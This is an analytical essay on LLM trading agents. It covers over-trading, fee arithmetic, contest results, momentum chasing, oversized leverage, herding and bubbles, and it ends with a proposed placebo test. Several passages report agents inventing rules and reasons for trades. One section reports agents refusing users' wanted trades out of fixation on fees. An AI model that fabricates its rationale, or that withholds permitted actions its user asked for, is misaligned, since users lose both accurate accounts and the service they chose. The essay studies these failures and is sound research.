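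The original judgement isn't necessarily the right one, but there is some evidence that the summaries lost useful information. Lee and colleagues tested them in a commercial forecasting product and reported that the correlation between forecasts and actual returns was about one-eighth lower with ordinary summaries than with the original documents.

The study covered a single summary, and its models placed no orders. But when different methods shortened the same document, the resulting judgements differed about a quarter of the time. If an agent acted on each judgement, a change of method could make it buy or sell even though the company had published nothing new.

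## Do trading agents over-trade, and are invented reasons the cause?

An agent that trades because a summary changed, or because it sees a trend in random price movements, pays the same fees as one that trades for a good reason, and those fees add up quickly.

### How often an agent has to be right

The break-even hit rate, ½ plus the round-trip cost divided by twice the size of each gain or loss, rises quickly when movements are small. With movements of 50 basis points and a cost of 11, an agent has to be right 61% of the time. (Eleven basis points is the rate that Barton and colleagues apply when they compare results across DXAP, their system for trading perpetual futures.)

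Holding a position for longer lowers the bar, because the price has more time to move while the fee stays the same. On a random walk, the typical movement grows with the square root of time. The ten Bitcoin prices in Claude's Alpha Arena prompt moved by about 7 basis points per three-minute step, which would give roughly these figures:

| Holding time | Typical movement (basis points) | Break-even hit rate |
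|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7 | none: the fee exceeds the gain |
| 1 hour | 31 | 68% |
| 1 day | 153 | 54% |
| 1 week | 406 | 51% |

Ten prices are far too few to estimate Bitcoin's volatility, but the pattern would be the same with better data. An agent that opens and closes a position within an hour needs a hit rate that very few traders reach.

For an agent with no edge, trading costs compound. If it makes ten round trips a day with its whole account, it keeps

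(1 − 0.0011)¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.83

of its money after 17 days, the length of Alpha Arena's first season. That is a loss of 17% without a single bad prediction. With five times leverage, two round trips a day are enough to lose the same amount, and ten would cost 61%.

Research on trading agents has often ignored trading costs. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates that daily trading costs 25 to 50 percentage points a year if a round trip costs 10 to 20 basis points. Only two of the systems it surveyed explicitly included trading costs. FinMem, which did not, reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares. When other researchers included costs and slightly changed the test period, it lost 22%, though the change of period may account for much of the reversal.

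### The households that traded most

The best-known evidence of over-trading is about people. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while those that traded least earned 18.5% and the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well, but the active households paid about 4% for an average round trip, nearly as much as the agents in DX Terminal Pro paid.

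Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence for over-trading, but brokerage records don't show how confident investors were. *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001) therefore compared men with women, because psychologists had found that men were more overconfident about finance. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. This fits the theory, although men and women may trade differently for other reasons.

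Research on trading agents has a similar gap because trades and fees are easy to count, but the cause of a trade is much harder to establish.

### What happened in Alpha Arena

In Nof1's early runs, agents kept taking profits smaller than the fees, and trading costs affected the results more than anything else. These runs led Nof1 to rewrite its prompt, but the company gives no figures for them and made several changes at once, so it's impossible to tell which changes helped.

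Press reports disagree about how the first season ended on 3 November 2025. Each model had started with $10,000. The table compares the results from Protos, converted to final balances, with those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
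| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The Protos figures are probably right. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports, citing the organisers, that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which fits $3,733 but not $4,126. Sina's Chinese overview *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (November 2026) gives percentages that match Protos for all six models. ForkLog attributes its numbers to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's own website showed worse results.

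Gemini made 238 trades and lost 57% of its money. Claude made 38 and lost 31%, while the winner, Qwen, made 43. Qwen traded far less often than Gemini but paid more in fees, $1,654 against $1,331, because its positions were much larger. At the exchange's base fee of 4.5 basis points per order, those fees imply that Qwen bought and sold about $3.7 million of contracts and Gemini about $3.0 million. An agent can therefore over-trade by volume even if it makes few trades.

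Fees also explain less of the result than Nof1's account of the early runs might suggest. Without fees, Gemini would still have lost about $4,340, so fees caused a little under a quarter of its loss. But they took more than 40% of the profit Qwen would otherwise have made.

All six models made money on only 25–30% of their trades. The break-even formula above assumes equal gains and losses, but an agent can break even with a hit rate this low if its gains are larger than its losses. Before fees, its average gain would have to be 3 times its average loss at a 25% hit rate, or about 2.3 times at 30%.

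Nof1's next contest, from 20 November to early December 2025, used tokens that track American technology stocks. Eight models traded under four sets of conditions: a baseline, strict stop-losses, a view of their rivals' results, and maximum leverage. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only 6 made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best when it could see its rivals' results, and that account was the most successful in the contest. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, about a hundred a day.

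Qwen made only 43 trades in the whole first season. Sina treats it as the same model in both contests and concludes that a change of market can reverse a model's behaviour. The instructions also changed, so the cause of the thirtyfold increase in trading is uncertain. A fixed tendency to invent reasons would not easily explain the increase, because the model would have had that tendency in the first season too.

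As of late November 2026, Nof1 had not started its second full season.

### More trades in other contests

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models, and the median model made money in only two. Contests like these are short and noisy, and most report trades and returns without trading costs, which makes it hard to separate over-trading from bad predictions. For example, *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that a version of Grok 4.20 made 424 trades in eight weeks on the prediction market Kalshi and lost 20%, and GLM-4.7 made 361 and lost 16%. Both may have lost money because they traded too often or because they predicted the events wrongly.

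HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live test in which ten models traded currencies, gold and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026, with $100,000 each. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek lost 15%, the most of any model, and Claude also lost heavily. The three most profitable models, Qwen, Kimi and Seed, each made between 500 and 800 trades. They still traded often, at about 12 to 19 trades a day, and the models also differed in how much leverage they used.

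Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested whether agents have an edge that could cover the cost of their trades. Six models managed portfolios chosen from 56 large American stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. They made decisions once every five trading days and saw each headline only after its publication time. Across 91 runs, none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad investment styles would explain. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision for a random stock from the same sector. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill, and Wang considers this result no better than chance.

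If these agents had no edge in picking stocks, each swap of one stock for another was over-trading, even at one decision a week. The same doesn't apply to the first purchase, because an agent that moves from cash into shares and then holds them can expect to earn the market's long-run return without any skill.

Some kinds of agent can find an edge. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had agents write programs that predict returns on futures, with all names and dates hidden. In 98% of valid runs on a fixed set of data, the predictions correlated with the outcomes in all four test periods, each about a year long. However, the tests left out trading costs, and on the researchers' own platform no agent in the controlled experiments beat their benchmark model. These agents also used a language model to build a forecasting tool from good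 data, whereas most contest agents use the language model itself to decide what to buy.

### A fleet that lost money before fees

DXAP has the most detailed record of how trading agents lose money. Over four days in August 2026, its agents profited on 41% of their round trips, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange, Hyperliquid. Over the week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the retail accounts made money overall.

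The retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders did, in 78% of entries against 60%, so one bad day for the whole market would hurt them more. Four days of data are too few to rule out that effect. Barton and colleagues warn that treating positions from the same day as independent makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. After that correction, the 9-point gap is less than one and a half standard errors.

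The agents don't seem to have been especially hasty. They held positions for a median of 2.05 hours, compared with 2.18 for the retail traders, and judging by the number of orders, they averaged very roughly one round trip per agent per day.

Fees explain only about a third of the DXAP agents' losses. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at the common fee rate and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. The difference implies about $63 million of round trips, on which the agents lost roughly 24 basis points before fees and another 11 in fees. In Barber and Odean's study, by contrast, costs explained nearly the whole gap between active and inactive households. Most of the DXAP accounts used simulated money, and the simulation assumed that every order filled at exactly the displayed price, so real trading costs would have been higher.

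An agent with a negative edge loses money on average with each extra trade, even without transaction costs. Trading less would have helped these agents, but so would almost anything that improved their trades.

Positions that lasted less than an hour had a median return of −0.15%, and those that lasted more than a day had a median of +0.23%. This difference doesn't show that the agents would have made money by holding the briefer positions for longer. Suppose an agent sets a stop-loss 2% below its entry price and a target 4% above it. On a random walk, positions that end at the target last 1.6 times as long on average as those that end at the stop, because the price has further to go. Positions held for longer would then have better returns even if the agent had no skill and no bad habits.

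### Buying what has just gone up

DXAP's agents had a well-documented bad habit of entering trades after a coin had risen by more than 0.75% in an hour. Barton and colleagues found that the agents did this 2.46 times as often as a trader choosing at random would. If 10% of the available choices at any moment had just risen that much, a random trader would make 10% of its entries after such rises, and the agents would make about 25%.

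The rises didn't continue. On average, the price had gained 1.37% in the four hours before entry and changed by −0.07% in the four hours after, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coins that agents picked during such rises also did about 8 basis points worse over the next hour than random choices would have done, so chasing rises cost these agents nearly as much per trade as the round-trip fees.

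In DX Terminal Pro, where the agents traded small tokens with real money, returns after an entry were also lower when the price had already risen more. Entries after a 10% rise returned about 38 basis points less than entries after no rise.

An agent can chase a price move without inventing a fact. If it writes "up 1.4% in four hours", it may be reporting the price correctly. Its mistake is to assume, without support, that the rise helps predict the price over the next four hours, and it may not write that assumption down. Qwen3-32B made the same mistake when it was only forecasting monthly stock returns and not placing orders.

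Part of the chasing came from the display. DXAP showed its agents a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded contracts. These contracts made up 46.5% of the agents' entries, compared with 8.9% for random choices. The agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had risen almost as much but wasn't on the list.

An agent that bought the third coin could have given the coin's recent gain as the reason. But the fourth coin had gained nearly as much and wasn't on the list. Barber and Odean found in 2008 that people also tend to buy stocks that have caught their attention. The comparison between third and fourth place is good evidence that the list affects which coin an agent buys, but it doesn't show that a shorter list would make the agent buy less often.

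### Thousands of chances to trade

Frequent calls can make a model trade often even if it decides to wait almost every time. Alpha Arena called each model every two or three minutes, or nearly 10,000 times in 17 days. At that rate, an agent that wrongly opened a position on one call in 200 would make about 49 needless trades. Even Gemini, the most active model for which Protos gives a count, opened a position on only about one call in 40.

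Turnover can be high even without frequent polling. In the stock benchmark KTD-Fin, Claude Opus 4.7 made decisions only once a day but turned over its portfolio of disguised stocks dozens of times a year. Neither Nof1 nor Barton and colleagues report an experiment that changed only the polling interval, so its contribution to high turnover is unknown.

Instructions can affect how often agents trade as much as opportunities do. At the lowest activity level in DX Terminal Pro, agents whose users had written insistent strategies traded on 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the others, though the activity setting still limited their trading. In DXAP, written strategies often overrode the setting entirely, and agents traded far more than their users had configured.

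These comparisons are between users who chose what to write, so those who wrote insistent strategies may differ in other ways. Sina reports that Nof1 also found that small changes of wording caused large shifts in trading frequency. In DX Terminal Pro's tests, removing a few percentages from the prompt restored the order of the activity levels. A trade that follows from a prompt demanding action may be a bad trade, but the agent didn't invent the reason for it.

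### Bets that are too large

*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Elm Wealth, 2026) tested four models on a game that the investment firm had first tried on people. The models read a Wall Street Journal front page one day before its publication, with references to market movements removed, and bet on the S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds. The game covered 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, and each model played it ten times.

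The instructions asked the models to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor who was betting all their financial wealth. The models' average stock bets were still between 7 and 12 times that wealth. On the first day in the game, stocks rose 2.70% and bonds fell 0.81%. Grok had bet an average of 15 times its wealth against stocks and 15 times its wealth on bonds, so it would have lost about 53% of its money that day.

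Elm Wealth compares these bets with a standard rule for position size, the Merton share. In the form used here, it sets the best volatility for a portfolio at

daily volatility = Sharpe ratio / risk aversion

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns. Claude achieved about 0.3 per day, and Elm Wealth puts a typical investor's risk aversion between 2 and 4, which implies that daily volatility should be 7.5–15%. The models' actual volatility was roughly 20–40%, although all four could explain the principle behind this calculation when they played a coin-flipping game.

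Large swings hurt because a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves only 75% of the money. Over many bets, growth per day is approximately the average return minus half the variance. A stronger version of Gemini, with more reasoning, earned an average of 8.3% a day with a volatility of 53.3%:

0.083 − 0.533² / 2 ≈ −0.06

It therefore lost money in the long run despite a positive average return. Elm Wealth then told the stronger models to "read" its book on position sizing before playing again:

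| Model | Right about direction | Average stock bet | Average final wealth, from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2× | $3.34 million |
| after the book | 65.3% | 1.7× | $1.37 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6× | $0.53 million |
| after the book | 57.9% | 3.3× | $1.30 million |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 6.1× | $2.76 million |
| after the book | 61.5% | 1.1× | $1.20 million |

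The models' bets shrank by two-thirds or more, while their predictions hardly changed. Gemini made money with roughly the same hit rate once it bet less, so its problem had mostly been the size of its bets. Claude and GPT-5 ended up with less money than before because their predictions had been good enough for larger bets to earn more.

But the models may have predicted well because they remembered what markets did on famous days before 2023, and Elm Wealth could only check for this by looking for signs of it in their reasoning. The models also made similar bets each time they played, so ten rounds provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. And because every player was offered the same 15 days, the game doesn't test whether a model would trade too often.

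DXAP's agents show a similar failure across far more trades. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the contract's volatility over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5.0 in every group. In the calmest group, hourly volatility was about 31 basis points, or 1.5% over a day, so a normal day's movement would change an agent's margin by about 7.5%. In the most volatile group, a normal day's movement would change it by about 43% at the same leverage. The exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

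These liquidations made up 205 of the 6,400 positions but accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Nearly two-thirds of the liquidations came from agents with a momentum strategy and the highest frequency setting, which held about 11% of the positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Combining a momentum strategy with frequent trading seems especially dangerous, although users who picked those settings may also have picked riskier options for other settings.

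Leverage mostly followed the user's risk setting or a number in the user's strategy. Agents' reasoning made little difference, even when it was relevant and specific. The developers tried to make agents calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation, and agents stated this distance on 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often (5.8% against 1.2%), perhaps because agents tended to do the calculation when they were already taking a larger risk.

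If a relevant calculation in the text doesn't change the size of a trade, one shouldn't assume that an invented reason does.

### Agents that were afraid of the fee

Agents can also trade less than their users want. DX Terminal Pro's developers called one version of this "fee paralysis". After the sentence about the 2.3% fee moved to the top of the prompt, mentions of fees jumped from 3% to 74%. Some agents then noticed a market movement but refused to act on it because of the fee. In the affected tests, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to observe.

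The developers moved the fee again, this time next to the information that tokens typically moved 10–50% a day. Fee-led observations fell below 10%. Barton and colleagues say they wanted agents to be aware enough of costs to avoid reflexive trading, without fixating on them.

It is less clear whether the paralysis hurt users financially. A round trip cost 4.6%, and neither system showed signs of an edge. In the live event, which used the repaired prompt, the median account ended with about half of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. An agent that refused to trade because of the fee would have disappointed a user who wanted an active trader, but it might well have kept more of the user's money. Barton and colleagues don't compare the paralysed agents' returns with those of the others.

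The fee was real, so this failure did not depend on an invented reason. Mentioning the fee prominently changed what the agents wrote and apparently what they did. This makes it more plausible that a prominent false statement, such as an invented rule at the top of an agent's memory, could do the same.

### Do invented reasons cause the extra trades?

Agents over-trade in some settings, and they invent reasons. The simplest way to connect the two would be to show that agents invent reasons more often when they trade than when they don't. In DX Terminal Pro, however, there was far more fabrication in decisions to observe than in trades.

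The live data still allow a rough upper limit on the effect of fabricated reasons. If every trade with a fabricated reason happened only because of the fabrication, then without fabrication there would have been 13% fewer trades at the start and 6% fewer at the end. By comparison, agents at the highest activity setting traded on six times the share of calls that agents at the lowest setting did.

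The limit could be too low. The labels may not count trends that agents see in noise, which are probably the most common invented reason for a trade. A rule that an agent made up earlier can also lead to later trades whose rationales look reasonable. The limit would have been far higher for sales in the pre-launch tests, 57% of which cited invented rules. However, fabricated reasons to wait must have prevented some trades.

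The most relevant experiment is Wang's. All five models that traded more than a few times favoured the stocks with the most positive news, but the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. Wang then reran two of the models both without headlines and with headlines from other stocks. The models earned as much as before, and their decisions were no worse.

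An agent that bought a stock because of another company's good news would have traded for a false reason, though one supplied by the experimenter. Wang's result suggests that such reasons neither helped nor hurt returns. But it measures the quality of decisions, not trading frequency. If trading costs were low, an agent could trade twice as often for false reasons without a visible change in its returns.

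Other evidence doesn't establish that invented reasons cause over-trading. The notes in Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets predicted later orders, but the same inclination could have produced both. Barton and colleagues made agents cite far fewer invented rules, but didn't report how many sales this prevented. The experiments on activity levels and leaderboards changed agents' behaviour by varying what the developers wrote or displayed, not what the agents invented.

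To show that invented reasons cause excess trades, researchers would have to change the reason and keep everything else the same. They could start from saved situations with random prices, where no reason to trade can be right and any extra trade loses money on average. The agent would write its reasoning, and the researchers would pause it before it placed an order. In some runs they would leave an invented breakout in the text, and in others they would replace it with "no identifiable cause" or a neutral passage of the same length. Then they would let the agent continue and record the number and size of its orders.

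If the orders stayed the same, the breakout had no effect on them. If they fell only when the text was "no identifiable cause", the phrase itself might have discouraged trading, as the fee sentence did. If there were fewer orders with the neutral passage than with the breakout, the invented reason had produced trades. The researchers would have to run the same test on invented reasons to wait, because an agent that stopped inventing both kinds of reason might trade more.

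No published study seems to have done this. For now, there is better evidence that polling, instructions, displays and chasing cause bad or excessive trades than that invented reasons do, though even for polling the evidence is mostly arithmetic.

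## What happens when many agents read the same prices?

An agent that buys because a price has risen also pushes the price up a little. If thousands of other agents see the new price within minutes, some will buy too, and each purchase gives the rest a slightly stronger reason to buy. The agents don't need to communicate, because they all see each trade's effect on the price.

A rough model shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose that *N* agents watch the same token, and that each purchase raises every agent's chance of buying it soon afterwards by *d*. One purchase then causes *R* = *N* × *d* further purchases on average, and each of those causes *R* more. As long as *R* is below 1, the total is

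1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

A reaction too weak to notice in one agent can move a whole market when enough agents share it. With 3,454 agents and a *d* of only 0.026 percentage points, *R* is 0.9, and each initial purchase turns into ten. Thirty agents that reacted just as weakly would make almost no extra purchases. If *R* reaches 1, the buying sustains itself until the agents run out of money or start to react differently.

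An agent's explanation may be partly true in such a market, since "strong buying momentum" correctly describes what has just happened. But it is a mistake to count each purchase as a separate judgement. If a thousand copies of one model buy after seeing the same chart, their purchases reflect something closer to one opinion than to a thousand.

### The rush for FEET

On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. In an average hour, the agents together made about 600 trades across all tokens. The third day may have been busier than average, but a rush this large is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The agents all ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and read the same market data.

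Agents also sold in bursts. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest burst, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Roughly 300,000 trades in 21 days come to about eight per token every ten minutes. If half were sales and the agents acted independently, chance would produce about 360 such bursts. If trading was concentrated in six of the twelve tokens at any one time, chance would produce more than 5,000. Trading must have been somewhat concentrated, because the game eliminated tokens as it went on.

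Barton and colleagues also found that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to differences in users' settings, strategies and existing holdings, since the agents all used the same model. But a window with one purchase and 400 sales would also count. At the average pace of trading, agents that tossed a coin between buying and selling would have made about 87% of their trades in such windows. The figure shows that the agents often disagreed, but it can't rule out rushes in which most of them traded in the same direction.

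Barton and colleagues compare the rushes to human speculation, in which traders buy whatever has caught their attention, and think that the shared model, prompt and market data probably amplified the effect. The agents' owners could also talk to each other and rewrite their agents' strategies, which might have contributed. An agent that explained buying FEET by writing "volume is rising" would have been right, but Barton and colleagues don't report what reasons the 1,544 buyers gave, so we can't tell how many were invented.

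A clearer case of a shared false explanation occurred in a test before the launch. Agents that misread the DOGPANTS crash as a reason to sell, although holders were due compensation, placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt had described the crash first. After the developers rewrote it to begin with the payout, the share of money that agents in the affected test group had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Agents that misread the same paragraph in the same way can all sell at once, even if none of them reacts to the others' trades.

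### Bubbles around a known price

In a laboratory market, researchers can fix what an asset is worth and measure how far traders push the price from that value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave 20 copies of a model 100 units of cash and four shares each, and let them trade for 30 rounds. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Fourteen units of cash earned 0.7 per round, the same as the average dividend, so a share was worth 14 throughout. The agents knew the dividends, the interest rate and the final payout.

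In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 units away from 14. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical gap was less than one unit. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, behaved more like a trend-follower. It forecast prices that were too high, and prices in its markets rose steadily without a crash, with a typical gap of about 5 units. When six different models traded together, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and there was a modest bubble in the third.

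Ouyang and Sui used the same kind of asset and told their agents that it was worth 14, but some models still formed large bubbles. The typical gap between price and value was almost 11 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.2 for its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's gap was 5.3, compared with 0.9 in the earlier study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 4.3, compared with 0.7. The two studies worded their instructions differently and ran for different numbers of rounds. Nobody has established which difference matters, so a model that keeps prices close to the asset's value with one prompt may not do so with another.

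Ouyang and Sui also had a language model score the agents' notes for twenty kinds of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it rose by about 0.2, and the score for following momentum rose by 0.18. Part of the first increase is automatic, because an agent can hardly plan to resell an overpriced share when the price is too low. An agent that knows a share is overpriced and hopes to sell it in time is making a risky bet on what other traders will do, not inventing a cause for the rise.

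Telling every agent to chase momentum apparently raised the average price from about 17 to about 22.

### Forecasts that come true

In both of those experiments, agents had limited cash and could decline to trade. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which forecasts set the price directly. Six agents forecast a stock's price over 50 periods and earned more points for greater accuracy. They placed no orders. In each period, the price was

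price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, from which they could calculate that the stock was worth 3 / 0.05 = 60, but they didn't know the formula.

If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98, so a high forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. Sustaining a bubble is harder, because forecasts have to average 312 to hold the price at 300, which means the agents must keep expecting growth of about 4% per period. Agents that extend the last rise in a straight line eventually forecast less growth than that.

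Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run, usually with peaks above 800, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Human traders had formed bubbles in five of six markets. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

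The researchers think that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a growth rate but don't settle on the value of 60. Memory of the original human experiment may also have helped GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash avoid bubbles, since both could name the experiment when given its instructions. But o3 could name it too, and formed a bubble every time.

The strongest evidence about reasoning comes from Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When reasoning was off but the prompt recommended methods such as quadratic or exponential models, bubbles formed in 52% of runs.

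The comparison shows that reasoning changed the model's forecasts, and through them the market, but not that invented reasons caused the change. The model had to write a short explanation before each forecast in both versions, and the reasoning mode also gave it more room to calculate. The model also had some basis for extrapolating. In a market full of trend-followers, a forecast of further rises is correct until the bubble bursts, so past prices help predict later ones, unlike past results in a series of coin flips.

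It would be risky for a trading agent to rely on this, because it would have to sell before the bubble burst.

Mixing models made the outcome less predictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini first forecast 60, then switched to trying to predict the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than with six Qwen agents. When GPT-5 Mini took Gemini's place, it also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and the bubbles grew more slowly. Adding a model that prices the stock correctly on its own therefore doesn't guarantee a stable market.

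### Following the crowd or ignoring it

Economists usually say that a trader herds when it ignores its own information to follow others, so many agents buying at once is not herding by itself. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four models for herding and compared them with 32 finance professionals from an earlier study.

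The asset in their experiment was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades. The price started at 50, and a fixed rule adjusted it after each trade. In the basic version, the models followed their hints, good or bad, in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. The models made the same trade whatever the hint, always against the crowd, in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. In a version where the price moved more slowly, the models followed their hints 97% of the time and the professionals 51%.

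The models' reasons are less impressive than their independence. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from the hint alone and ignored what the other traders had done. One agent received a bad hint after four sales in a row had helped push the price down to 15.52. It bought, because a bad hint on its own implies a value of 30. But the price already reflected the other traders' hints, and combining it with the agent's own gives a probability of

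(0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 0.07

that the asset is worth 100. The agent had paid 15.52 for something worth about 7.

In the version with slower prices, following the crowd would have been the more profitable choice in 37% of decisions. The models never did it until the prompt told them when it would be profitable, and then they did it in 47% of decisions. When the colours of the hints were changed so that red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time. Llama 3 once bought at a price of 99 despite a bad hint, citing the "increasing market price and previous buy decisions".

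Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice might mean fewer bubbles. That is reasonable for agents with separate sources of information. But an agent that sees only the public price chart has no private hint to rely on, so the experiment is weak evidence about a rush like the one for FEET.

Copies of one model don't always act alike, even with the same information. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies investors who must decide whether to withdraw from a fund before its investments mature. Withdrawals hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss. For example, suppose 100 investors each hold one unit and 40 of them withdraw. If the fund has to sell 1.25 units of assets to raise each unit of cash, it sells 50 units, and the other 60 investors share the remaining 50. Each of them loses a sixth of their holding before any later returns.

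Anand and colleagues extracted from each model's written reasoning what it expected the other investors to do, why, and how that belief led to its decision. When the fund's prospects were middling, it was sensible to do what the other investors did, whether that was staying or withdrawing. In these cases, models with identical prompts formed different beliefs, each backed by a consistent explanation, and only some withdrew. When the investors instead each received their own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's prospects, their beliefs converged and their decisions came close to the theoretical prediction.

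Agents that share a model therefore don't necessarily herd, and varied explanations may even prevent herding. The researchers think the extracted stories help show why the models decide as they do. That is plausible, but a story can fit a decision without having produced it, as can the rationale a single trading agent gives.

### Why the results differ

| | What agents know about the value | What moves the price | Result |
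|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | The final payout of 14 | Agents' orders | Mostly close to 14 |
| Ouyang and Sui | The value of 14 | Agents' orders | Anything from accurate prices to large bubbles |
| Saxena and colleagues | Enough to calculate 60 | Agents' forecasts | Bubbles with 5 of 15 models |
| Hansen and Lee | A private hint, right 70% of the time | A fixed rule after each trade | Little herding without instructions |
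| Barton and colleagues | No fixed value | Agents' orders | Large rushes, with trades in both directions |

A known share value gives agents a reason to stop buying, but it doesn't always prevent a bubble. Llama 3.1 helped to form one even though the share had a known value of 14. Newer models don't reliably trade more steadily. GPT-4o was far steadier than GPT-3.5 in one study, but the later o3 formed a bubble in every run of another study.

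How agents affect the price probably matters a great deal. In Saxena and colleagues' market, each extra point in the average forecast adds 0.95 points to the price, and nobody can profit by selling an overpriced stock. The order-based markets let agents sell only shares they already owned. No study has varied how agents affect the price while keeping the models and prompts the same, so the effect remains uncertain.

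All of these markets were tiny. The laboratory experiments with prices had 6 to 24 agents per market, and no outsiders could trade against them. DX Terminal Pro used real money, but its total volume over three weeks was about $20 million, in twelve tokens created for the event. Only agents running on one model could make ordinary trades there.

On a large exchange, one agent's purchase barely moves the price, so *d* in the model above would be much smaller. Other traders could bet against a bubble, and agents from different companies would use different models, prompts and data. Enough similar agents could still offset these differences. To estimate *R* for a real market, researchers would need to know how much of the trading comes from language models and how similarly those models react to the same price change. None of these studies measures either. Such a rush is most likely in small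 tokens, because a few hundred purchases can still move their prices.

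## How can one test whether an agent is trading on noise?

In a market full of similar agents, a price rise may predict more buying, so an agent that chases it isn't necessarily trading on noise. Researchers can remove this doubt with a placebo test, in which they run the agent on data they know contains no signal and compare what it writes and orders with what it does on real data. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, and the parts fit together into a six-step protocol.

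The agent should run in its normal harness with simulated money. It should start each run with an empty memory, because notes from one kind of data could affect its behaviour on another.

### Step 1: simulated random walks

The simplest placebo is a random walk with the same volatility as the real market. Drawing every price change from a bell curve would give a chart without the calm and turbulent periods of real markets, and an agent might behave differently just because the chart looks odd. It is better to keep the size of each real change, |*r*ₜ|, and toss a coin for its direction:

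*r*′ₜ = *s*ₜ × |*r*ₜ|, where *s*ₜ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

If the agent watches several cryptocurrencies, a single random draw at each time step should decide whether all their price moves keep or reverse their real direction, so that the prices still move together. The test harness then recalculates every indicator from the new prices. Any cause the agent gives for a rise or fall in these prices is invented, and each round trip loses, on average, its trading costs.

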